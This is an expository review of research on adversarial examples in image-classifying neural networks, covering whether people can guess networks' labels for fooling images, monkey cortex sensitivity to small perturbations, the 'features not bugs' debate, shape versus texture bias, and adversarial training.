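Zhou and Firestone asked whether people can tell what a network would call an image. They told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer, with no time limit. About 1,800 people took part online, in eight experiments with images from five published sets. The makers of these images designed them only to fool networks, without any model of the eye.

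Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. Most of the averages below come from a reanalysis of their data by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

| Images | Choice | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
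| The same 48 | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same 48, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 images of colored static | Which image fits a given label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
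| Computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

The evolved patterns and the static are fooling images from the 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". That description was too strong for most of the 48 patterns, because people preferred the network's label to a random one for 45 of them. People did about equally well whether they guessed the machine's answer or named the image themselves, so the result doesn't depend on asking them to think like a machine.

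The experiments provide less evidence about small perturbations, because people can see the changes in the altered digits, corner patches and altered surfaces. The corner patches cover only about 2% of the pixels, but some look like a tiny version of the object that the network identifies. In a well-known example of a small perturbation, tiny changes to every pixel of a panda photograph make a network classify it as a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find the gibbon in the altered photograph.

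They proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture, which concerns attacks that produce visible noise, work on many networks and under many conditions, and fool a system that recognizes ordinary images as well as people do. The conjecture is that images from such an attack will tend to look to people like the class the system reports. They also wrote that their participants probably did not recognize most of the images in the usual sense, and would have had trouble naming the target without a list of labels.

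### How much agreement there was

Dujmović and colleagues objected to counting everyone who beat chance as agreeing with the network. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who picks at random matches the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, about 45% of people picking at random would count as agreeing with the network. In the two experiments with 48 labels, 88% and 90% of participants counted as agreeing, but none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half of the images.

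Agreement also varied greatly between images. One evolved pattern looks so much like a chain-link fence that most people called it one, but for 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. On average, the network's label was the ninth or tenth most popular of the 48, and it was the most popular for at most a quarter of the images. A label unrelated to the image would usually rank much lower, near the middle of the list. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people used properties such as color and curvature to rule out most labels, then guessed among the rest.

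They tested this by showing 200 people ten of the evolved patterns with four labels for each and varying the alternatives to the network's label. For an image with a glowing orange curve, which AlexNet labels "volcano", half of the participants chose among volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can have such a curve. The others chose among volcano and three random labels. Across the ten images, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with the competing ones, where chance was 25%. The network was more than 99% confident of its answer when choosing among all 1,000 labels, whereas people found that the orange curve fit a lighter about as well as a volcano.

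In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues had 100 people pick the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each class. A new group then saw either the most convincing images or the least convincing ones, with random alternatives. Their agreement with the network was well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing, although the network was equally confident about both. The features that lead the network to a label are therefore present in some images that people are less likely than chance to give that label.

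The team also made new images of static by starting from random noise and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident. They showed 200 people three of these images at a time, with photographs of a target class, and asked which image contained that object. People did no better than chance overall, and they did not do significantly better on any single image. The eight static images that Zhou and Firestone had used came from the 2014 evolutionary search, so how researchers make a fooling image affects whether people can decipher it.

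### The reply in the published reviews

The journal eLife published the peer reviews of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues alongside it. Firestone was one of the reviewers, and most of the detailed comments come from "reviewer #1", who writes as an author of the 2019 paper. The reviewer argues that the earlier paper aimed only to show that fooling images are not "totally unrecognizable", and that counting participants suits this aim. In the same way, to refute the claim that a diet is completely ineffective, it is enough to show that 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if nobody loses much. The reviewer also points out that average agreement remained above chance in all eight experiments, and quotes Nguyen as saying that "totally unrecognizable" may have been an overstatement.

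Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen and his co-authors had claimed only that such images are possible, which is still true. They add, correctly, that Zhou and Firestone had claimed more than the reviewer suggests. The 2019 paper describes "surprisingly universal agreement" and compares the network's first and second choices to try to show that people pick up more than superficial resemblance. Dujmović and colleagues' experiment with competing labels is also good evidence that much of the agreement comes from simple properties such as color.

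The reviewer's best argument is that the critics, being human, could see which labels would appeal to other people and chose those as the alternatives. Zhou and Firestone had never claimed that the network's label would be people's favorite among all 1,000. The near-chance result therefore shows that people can find other labels that fit equally well, not that the network's label doesn't fit.

Other reviewers asked whether networks would agree with one another on these images. The question matters because many of the 2014 images that fooled one network did not fool another. Dujmović and colleagues then added an experiment with 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks gave the same answer. People again agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternatives were random, and slightly below chance when the alternatives were competing labels. But the team had chosen the competing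 labels using 20 people's written descriptions of what the images looked like to them, so the choice again favored the human answers.

Reviewer #1 accepts that people performed at chance on the new static images, but attributes this to the limits of the eye. Dujmović and colleagues reject this explanation for fooling images in general. They note that one search method produced both images that people could decipher and images they couldn't, and that networks also fail when an object changes color or pose. Their argument is less convincing for images made by following a gradient, because the part that determines the network's answer may be too faint to see among the random noise. The reviewer cites the eye-like layer that Elsayed and colleagues used as a sign that matching the eye makes attacks easier for people to decipher. Veerabadran and colleagues have since weakened that evidence by finding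 no reliable benefit from adding such a layer.

The two sides disagree less about the data than about which similarities are meaningful. People and networks can both use an orange curve as a feature, but only the network classifies an image as a volcano based on that curve alone. The same is true of the red stitching in the "baseball" image.

### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues used altered photographs again, with perturbation sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and let people take as long as they wanted. At a size of 2, no color value changes by more than 0.8% of the full range, which is within the 1% limit in the "crocodile conjecture" of Wichmann and Geirhos.

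With unlimited time, people name the object in the photograph, so the team designed a question that they couldn't answer by recognizing the object. Participants saw two differently altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Each of the three experiments recruited about 390 people online. The table shows how far choices shifted from 50% in the direction the networks predicted, as a 95% confidence interval over all four perturbation sizes.

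| The two versions of the photograph | Shift from 50% | Possible alternative explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cat altered to look more like a cat to networks, and the same cat altered to look less like one | 3 to 5 points | One version may just be sharper |
| An omelet altered toward "cat", and the same omelet with the perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | One version may look more distorted |
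| An omelet altered toward "cat", and the same omelet altered toward "truck" | 5 to 7 points | People may not know what to make of the question |

The comparison of "cat" with "truck" is the most informative, because the team used the same pairs of images to ask about both classes. People had to pick the more cat-like omelet in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Their answers changed with the question, so the perturbations must have influenced them in a class-specific way. If they had just preferred the sharper or cleaner version, they would have picked the same image both times.

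The bias grew with the perturbation size but was already statistically reliable at a size of 2. At that size, in the experiment with two target classes, people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that had played no part in making the images chose it on 85.3%. Inattentive participants probably pulled the human average toward 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

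These results don't show that people misidentify the photographs. People made relatively few errors when the team asked them to classify single altered images, even when the alterations had a size of 16. One omelet can look very slightly more like a cat than another and still look like an omelet. A 2-point bias in a forced choice is therefore compatible with the crocodile conjecture.

The study is still evidence that people are at least slightly sensitive to what adversarial perturbations contain. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They doubt that the shared sensitivity comes from the brain-like design of convolutional networks, because perturbations made with transformers biased people too. In separate tests the average was 52.5% for transformers and 51.5% for convolutional networks, a difference that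 could be due to chance. But when 396 people saw one image of each kind side by side, with a perturbation size of 16, they reliably picked the transformer's image as looking more like the target. The transformers' perturbations also contained more visible edges. People tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had more edges, but the correlation was weak (0.16), so edges explain only a small part of the preference.

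### Moving neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

All these experiments used images made for networks, so they can't reveal weaknesses peculiar to biological vision. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, looked for such weaknesses in a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in its IT cortex and searched for small changes to photographs that would most alter the activity there.

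They couldn't compute gradients through the monkey's brain, so they built a model of it. They started from an adversarially trained network and repeated the following steps over six days:

1. Use the model to find, for each recording site, the change to a photograph that should raise or lower its activity the most.
2. Show the monkey the original and altered photographs for a tenth of a second each, and record the responses.
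3. Retrain the model on those responses, so that the next day's changes work better.

Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7 times. Random noise of the same size had much less effect, as it had in the first experiments on networks.

To compare neurons with network units, Guo and colleagues calculated a normalized sensitivity:

sensitivity(ε) = average over photographs x of [ max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ ], with ‖δ‖₂ at most ε

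Here r(x) is the response to a photograph, δ is the change to the photograph, and σ is how much the site's response normally varies between photographs. The size of the change, ‖δ‖₂, is the measure Szegedy and colleagues minimized in 2013, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1.73. If the 2013 ostrich pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels, their average change was about 2.5 on this scale. The smallest changes used by Veerabadran and colleagues come to at most about 3.5, and Guo and colleagues put those of Elsayed and colleagues at 48.7.

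The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the next-to-last layer of a standard ResNet-50, which fits the usual view that biological vision is more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. This second difference could be larger than measured, because the team could search the networks directly but had only an approximate model of the monkey's neurons. The figure for the neurons is therefore a lower limit on their sensitivity to small changes.

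The changes could also override a site's normal preference. One site responded weakly to pictures of dogs, but a change of size 2.5 made its response as strong as to its most preferred class. Across 17 sites, the size needed was about 4 on average. At a size of 10, pictures from the least preferred classes produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the most preferred ones. The altered pictures did not usually look like the preferred class. Sabour and colleagues' altered pictures of cars had a similar effect on units in Caffenet, so in both monkeys and networks, a preference that holds for ordinary photographs can fail for slightly altered ones.

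This complicates two arguments that human vision is immune. One is that tiny changes never get past the eye. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of images and asked whether they were identical. With changes of size 1, people were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet sites in monkey IT, about six stages of processing beyond the eye, responded measurably to changes of that size. If human neurons behave similarly, some changes that people can't report reach the part of the brain that supports object recognition.

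The other is that people recognize objects robustly because the neurons involved are themselves robust. Guo and colleagues call the combination of sensitive neurons and apparently robust perception a paradox, and suggest two possible explanations. Object recognition in primates may be less robust than anyone has noticed, or the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons, either within IT or in the areas that receive its output. The experiment can't show which is right, because the monkey only had to look at the images, not identify anything. Each change was also designed to alter the response at one site, which is easier than altering the responses at the many sites that together distinguish a dog from a car.

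An earlier study, by Li Yuan and co-workers in 2020, did test behavior. According to Guo and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues, the researchers altered pictures of faces using a network fitted to face-selective neurons in monkeys, and this shifted the choices of both monkeys and people in the intended direction. The changes, of sizes 21 to 43, were clearly visible, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of tiny changes.

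### Guessing an error, leaning toward it and making it

When people can guess the wrong label a network gave an image, the image has some property they connect with that label. They may still see that the image doesn't show the object, and may never rely on that property alone to recognize the real object. Their guesses are evidence that people and networks share some features, mostly for fooling images and images with visible changes.

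A slight bias toward the network's error is more direct evidence about whether people and networks are sensitive to the same features. In the earlier example, the network scores "chair" as s + n, and people use s but don't notice n. The experiments with small changes suggest that people sometimes give n a little weight, even if they can't say what they are responding to. The effect shows only when s doesn't favor either choice, as with two versions of the same omelet. In the network, a small change to the image can make n outweigh s. People and networks may therefore differ partly in how much they rely on certain features, not only in which features they have.

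The nearest people have come to calling an altered photograph of a chair an ostrich is the 2018 result, in which they made a few more mistakes between two given classes after glimpsing a visibly altered picture. When the changes were small and they had time to look, they still named the original object. The ostrich pictures therefore remain a counterexample to the claim that people and networks have the same sensitivities, although perturbations built on adversarially trained networks can change what people see. Guo and colleagues propose testing whether people are vulnerable to small changes of their own by repeating their day-by-day search with an observer's answers instead of neural activity.

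## Which image properties networks rely on, from 2018

In the earlier example, a network scores "chair" as s + n, where people use s and hardly notice n. Adversarial examples don't show whether n is an accident of training that has nothing to do with chairs or a real regularity in photographs of chairs that people overlook. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that n is often a real regularity.

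### Useful features and robustly useful ones

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two classes, such as cats (y = 1) and dogs (y = −1). In their usage, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, even if no visual system uses it. They scale f so that it averages zero over all images and has a variance of 1. A feature is *useful* if it is correlated with the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

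It is *robustly useful* if it stays correlated when an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

average of [ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a measure of ear shape is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a small change to the image can move it by at most 0.1. Its correlation with the label falls from 1 to 0.9 under attack, so it is robustly useful. Another measure might have a correlation of 0.5, but a small change to the image can move it by 2. An attacker can lower its correlation to −1.5, which makes it evidence for the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call the second measure a useful, non-robust feature.

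Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, however fragile. A small calculation, based on the kind of data they analyze mathematically, shows why using fragile features can be the right choice. Say the computer takes two independent measurements of each picture:

| Measurement | Average for cats | Average for dogs | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
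| x₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The best classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance, so its score is x₁ + 40x₂, and a positive score means "cat". A typical cat scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering x₁ by 0.2 only reduces the score to 4.8, but lowering x₂ by 0.2 reduces it to 1 − 4 = −3, which means "dog". Yet a classifier that ignored x₂ would get only 84% of ordinary pictures right, while one that uses both measurements gets almost 99%. The classifier is vulnerable because a change of 0.2 is large compared with the natural variation in x₂ but small by the attacker's measure.

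### Training on images that look mislabeled

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the adversarial changes could teach a network the correct classes:

1. Train a standard network on correctly labeled images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image.
3. Alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
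4. Give the altered image the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set looks mislabeled, with a dog labeled "cat", for example. In one version, the team picked the target labels at random, so the visible object barely helps predict the label. In the other, each class had a fixed target label, so all dogs might be labeled "cat" and all cats "bird". The visible object then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learns this rule will call real dogs "cats" and get nearly every test image wrong.

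| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's categories into a few broad classes. With fixed targets, the new network learned from images of dogs labeled "cat" and still recognized many real cats. It must have learned from the small changes made to the dog images, so those changes must contain patterns that also appear in real photographs of cats.

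This result largely answers the objection that adversarial images are too improbable to matter. The altered images may never occur naturally, but the patterns the alterations exploit occur in ordinary photographs and help predict their labels. The experiment doesn't measure how much a normally trained network relies on these patterns, because that network's training images also show the objects their labels name.

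In a companion experiment, the team tried to remove the fragile patterns. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activity in the next-to-last layer. Sabour and colleagues had used a similar search to match a car image's activity to a dog image's. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images did well on ordinary test images and had some resistance to small adversarial changes. When the team used a standard network to make the images, the new network was again accurate but had almost no resistance. The training images therefore affect vulnerability even when the training procedure stays the same.

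### What this explains about transfer

If fragile patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and a change that exploits them in one network will work on another. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target relabeled images they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after normal training. The linear explanation also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks, and it is compatible with this account.

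On this view, the network is right about the data but relies on different features than people do. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decide that a tail is a proper reason to say "cat" and a faint pattern is not. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss the patterns because our eyesight isn't sharp enough or because our minds can't grasp fine detail spread over a whole image. The first explanation would fit Firestone's argument about the limits of the eye.

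### Objections and replies

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially skeptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the relabeling experiment. It reports no failed replications, so the disagreement was about what the result means.

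Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the new network might be learning from faint traces of visible features. If the targets are random, a visible feature such as ear shape starts out unrelated to the labels. But pushing every image slightly toward its target can also shift ear shape slightly toward that target, and a network could learn from the shift. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so visible features explain part of the random-target result, possibly more than a linear classifier can detect. With fixed targets, it got 6.8%, which is below chance. The 43.7% accuracy in the fixed-target experiment is therefore much better evidence that the network learned from fragile patterns than the higher accuracy with random targets.

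In another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh looked for such features in linear classifiers that separate trucks from frogs. Among the main directions in which the images vary, those that capture fine detail were fragile but hardly useful. He could make a useful, fragile feature by adding many of these together, each with the right sign. He could also make one by mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. This mixture fits the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although the part that predicts the label is robust.

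Ilyas and his team accept that the definition is too loose but say their experiment excludes such mixtures. Altering an image of a dog toward "cat" would change only the useless part of the mixture. The useful part would still indicate "dog", so a network trained on the relabeled images would associate it with the wrong class and fail on real photographs.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that networks can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Eric Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and had it label all 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 it got wrong and trained a new network on those images with their wrong labels. The new network classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly. He also used a network trained to classify handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might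 be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels then classified 91% of real digits correctly.

Wallace concludes that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the new network partly copies the first. The team replies that copying would be useless if the first network's features did not predict labels in real images. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, and a new network can learn from this mistake that green suggests frogs. This is a reasonable answer, but in giving it the team concedes that learning from mislabeled images doesn't by itself show that the features are imperceptible, since people can see a green background.

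Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gave the strongest evidence that some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. He searched for changes that would fool one network while ten other networks, trained on the same data, kept giving the correct answer. If L is the loss of the network under attack and Lᵢ the loss of another network i, the search reduces

L(x + δ, target class) + average over i of Lᵢ(x + δ, correct class)

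He then repeated the relabeling experiment on CIFAR-10, giving each class the label of the next class in the list. The table gives his results for changes with ‖δ‖₂ up to 2.5, five times the limit in the original experiment.

| | Standard changes | Nakkiran's changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success against the network under attack | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
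| After training on the altered images: correct answers on ordinary images | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After training on the altered images: answers that name the next class instead | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's changes fooled the original network almost every time but rarely fooled a new one. A network trained on the altered images learned nothing useful from the changes. It relied on the visible object instead, and so predicted the class after the correct one in the list. He calls these adversarial examples "bugs" because they exploit a peculiarity of one network rather than a pattern in the data.

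He also produced bugs in a task with no fragile patterns to find. The images were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. Pixel values ran from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After a ResNet-18 had memorized the wrong labels, a change of only 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorizing errors.

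Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that removing every bug would still leave the examples that do. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because the changes that taught a new network nothing were also the ones that didn't transfer.

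"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is less convincing in its claim that networks trained on its fixed-target images followed the fragile patterns more than the visible objects. That held in the paper's own tests, but Nakkiran got a different result using standard changes under a max-norm limit of 8/255. His network gave the correct answer for 23.7% of ordinary images and named the next class for 40.4%. Since the training labels had paired each visible object with the next class, the visible objects had more influence. The balance seems to depend on how the images are altered.

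### Other ways of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether a pattern is useful if it helps only networks trained on labels. They used the imitation method of Ilyas and colleagues to make one set of images with robust features and another with non-robust ones. Then they trained networks on each set in four ways. One used labels, and the other three taught networks without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. Finally, they fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned.

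Li and colleagues express accuracy as a share of what the same training method achieves with natural images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79% of normal accuracy and non-robust features only 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

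The patterns predict labels in photographs the network has never seen, so calling them "not real" is too strong. They also came from networks trained on labels, so they were likely to suit that kind of training best. But the result suggests that the patterns networks learn depend partly on the task, not on the data alone.

Li and colleagues also cast doubt on the companion experiment's result. Networks trained on the supposedly robust images showed only limited resistance to AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and hardly any if trained without labels. The relabeling experiment doesn't depend on the companion experiment's result.

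### Shape against texture

Fragile patterns are hard to describe because people can't see them. Researchers also studied which visible properties networks rely on. Networks did poorly on sketches, which have shape but no texture, and well on pictures whose overall shape had been scrambled, although many researchers had expected them to rely on shape.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture, using images in which the two indicate different classes. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. The team made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories,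 using only objects and textures that all four of their networks had recognized in separate images.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. *Shape bias* is the share of decisions that follow shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither don't count, and there were many of these from both people and networks.

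| | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People and networks both recognized nearly all the original objects and textures, so they differ mainly in which cue they follow when shape and texture conflict. AlexNet, the oldest of these networks and the least accurate on ImageNet, was the closest to people, which does not fit the idea that rising accuracy would bring networks closer to human vision.

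The bias toward texture can change with the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. It reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs without having trained on any, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the stylized ones. The same architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to favor it.

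### Networks that see only small patches

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, two of Geirhos's co-authors, had built networks called BagNets that cannot use overall shape. BagNets are modified ResNet-50s that process small patches of an image and combine the evidence regardless of how the patches fit together. The table gives the top-5 accuracy that Geirhos and colleagues report for BagNets after training and testing on each kind of image.

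| Network | Patch size in pixels | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |

BagNet-33, which never relates one part of an object to another, was slightly more accurate than the 2012 ImageNet winner (83.6%), although the two were tested on different images. A network can therefore reach roughly the accuracy that impressed researchers in 2012 without recognizing whole objects.

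BagNets show that small image patches are enough for high accuracy, but not that ordinary networks rely only on such patches. A ResNet-50 might also use the arrangement of parts. It is more accurate than BagNet-33 on ordinary photographs, which suggests that it uses some information from larger areas.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the texture account, arguing that the conflict-image test favored texture for networks and shape for people. The "texture" often included recognizable shapes, because a texture made from chairs contains pieces of chairs. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the image than the object did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have prompted them to answer by shape.

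They also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict but still do well without texture when shape is available. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and recorded how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of a part. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and converted images to gray to remove color. Twenty people saw the same images for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names instead of icons.

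| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Color removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
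| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than weakening texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training reduced this reliance in ResNet-50 but not in EfficientNet.

However, the comparison between cues is uneven. In the team's own measurements, which used nearly the same settings, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. Shape may have seemed more important because the team removed more of it. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which could mislead a network in other ways.

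Comparing people and networks on the same cue avoids the first problem, and the difference that Geirhos and colleagues found still appears. When texture was weakened, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. That network relies on texture more than people do, even if it relies on local shape more still. But a network that used only texture should have coped with the shuffled images, because their pieces were about 37 pixels wide and kept their texture. It is therefore fair to call standard networks "biased towards texture" when cues conflict, but they also use other image properties.

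Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images relied most on color, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than the others did. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that a network uses whatever predicts the label in its training data.

### Why more shape bias need not bring robustness

An image property of any kind is fragile if a very small change to the image can alter it. A texture can be robust. For example, nobody can turn a cat's fur into convincing elephant skin by changing each pixel value by 1%, and people recognize elephant skin as easily as networks do. Textures and fragile patterns are easy to confuse because networks use both more than people do and both can consist of fine, local detail.

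The overlap is probably greatest in detail too fine for people to notice. Photographs filtered to keep only their finest detail look plain gray to people, but a network trained on them can still reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues welcome this as another example of useful features that mean nothing to people.

Cue-conflict images measure which of two visible cues a network follows, so they reveal little about fragile patterns. Suppose a network's score for "cat" is shape + texture + n, where n is the contribution of fragile patterns, and a negative score means "elephant". For a cat with elephant skin, shape might contribute 5, texture −2 and n 0, so the network answers "cat". If a small change to an ordinary photograph of a cat can move n to −9, the network will classify it as an elephant, even if shape and texture contribute 5 and 2. The network could therefore have a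 shape bias of 100% and still have adversarial examples. Its measure of shape may also be fragile, if small changes can weaken real edges or add false ones.

Geirhos and colleagues reported that their stylized training "improves accuracy and robustness", but they meant robustness to distortions such as noise and low contrast. Their network performed better on almost all of these, though worse on blur. The first experiments on digits had shown that resistance to random noise is a poor predictor of resistance to adversarial changes.

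Shape bias may not have caused the improvement. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and co-workers as evidence that stylized training images may improve robustness whether or not they increase shape bias. They also cite a 2024 study by Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper, which found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network performs on new kinds of images.

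## Whether training against perturbations makes features human-like

If the fragile patterns that networks use are real regularities in photographs, collecting more photographs won't stop a network from learning them, but changing the training objective might. Adversarial training penalizes a network whenever a small change to an image can mislead it, so fragile patterns no longer help it meet the objective. Researchers developed this method mainly as a defense against attacks, but they can also use it to test whether a network becomes more like people when its objective changes and its design and training photographs stay the same.

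### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L on images x with labels y. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues stated adversarial training as a min-max problem, with a second optimization inside the first:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum finds the most damaging change δ within the perturbation size ε. The outer minimum finds weights that perform well despite that change. The label y stays the same for every permitted change, so by choosing ε, researchers build in an assumption about which changes people would ignore.

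Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it by taking several small steps, a method called projected gradient descent. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet in this way. They measured ‖δ‖ on the same scale as Guo and colleagues. For ε = 3.0, one training step goes as follows:

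1. Take a batch of labeled images and set δ to zero for each.
2. Compute how the loss depends on the pixels, and move δ a distance of 0.5 in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. If ‖δ‖ is now above 3.0, shrink δ until it equals 3.0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until δ has moved seven times.
5. Adjust the network's weights once to lower the loss on the altered images.

The 2014 version of adversarial training updated the perturbation δ only once. Updating δ seven times and the weights once takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

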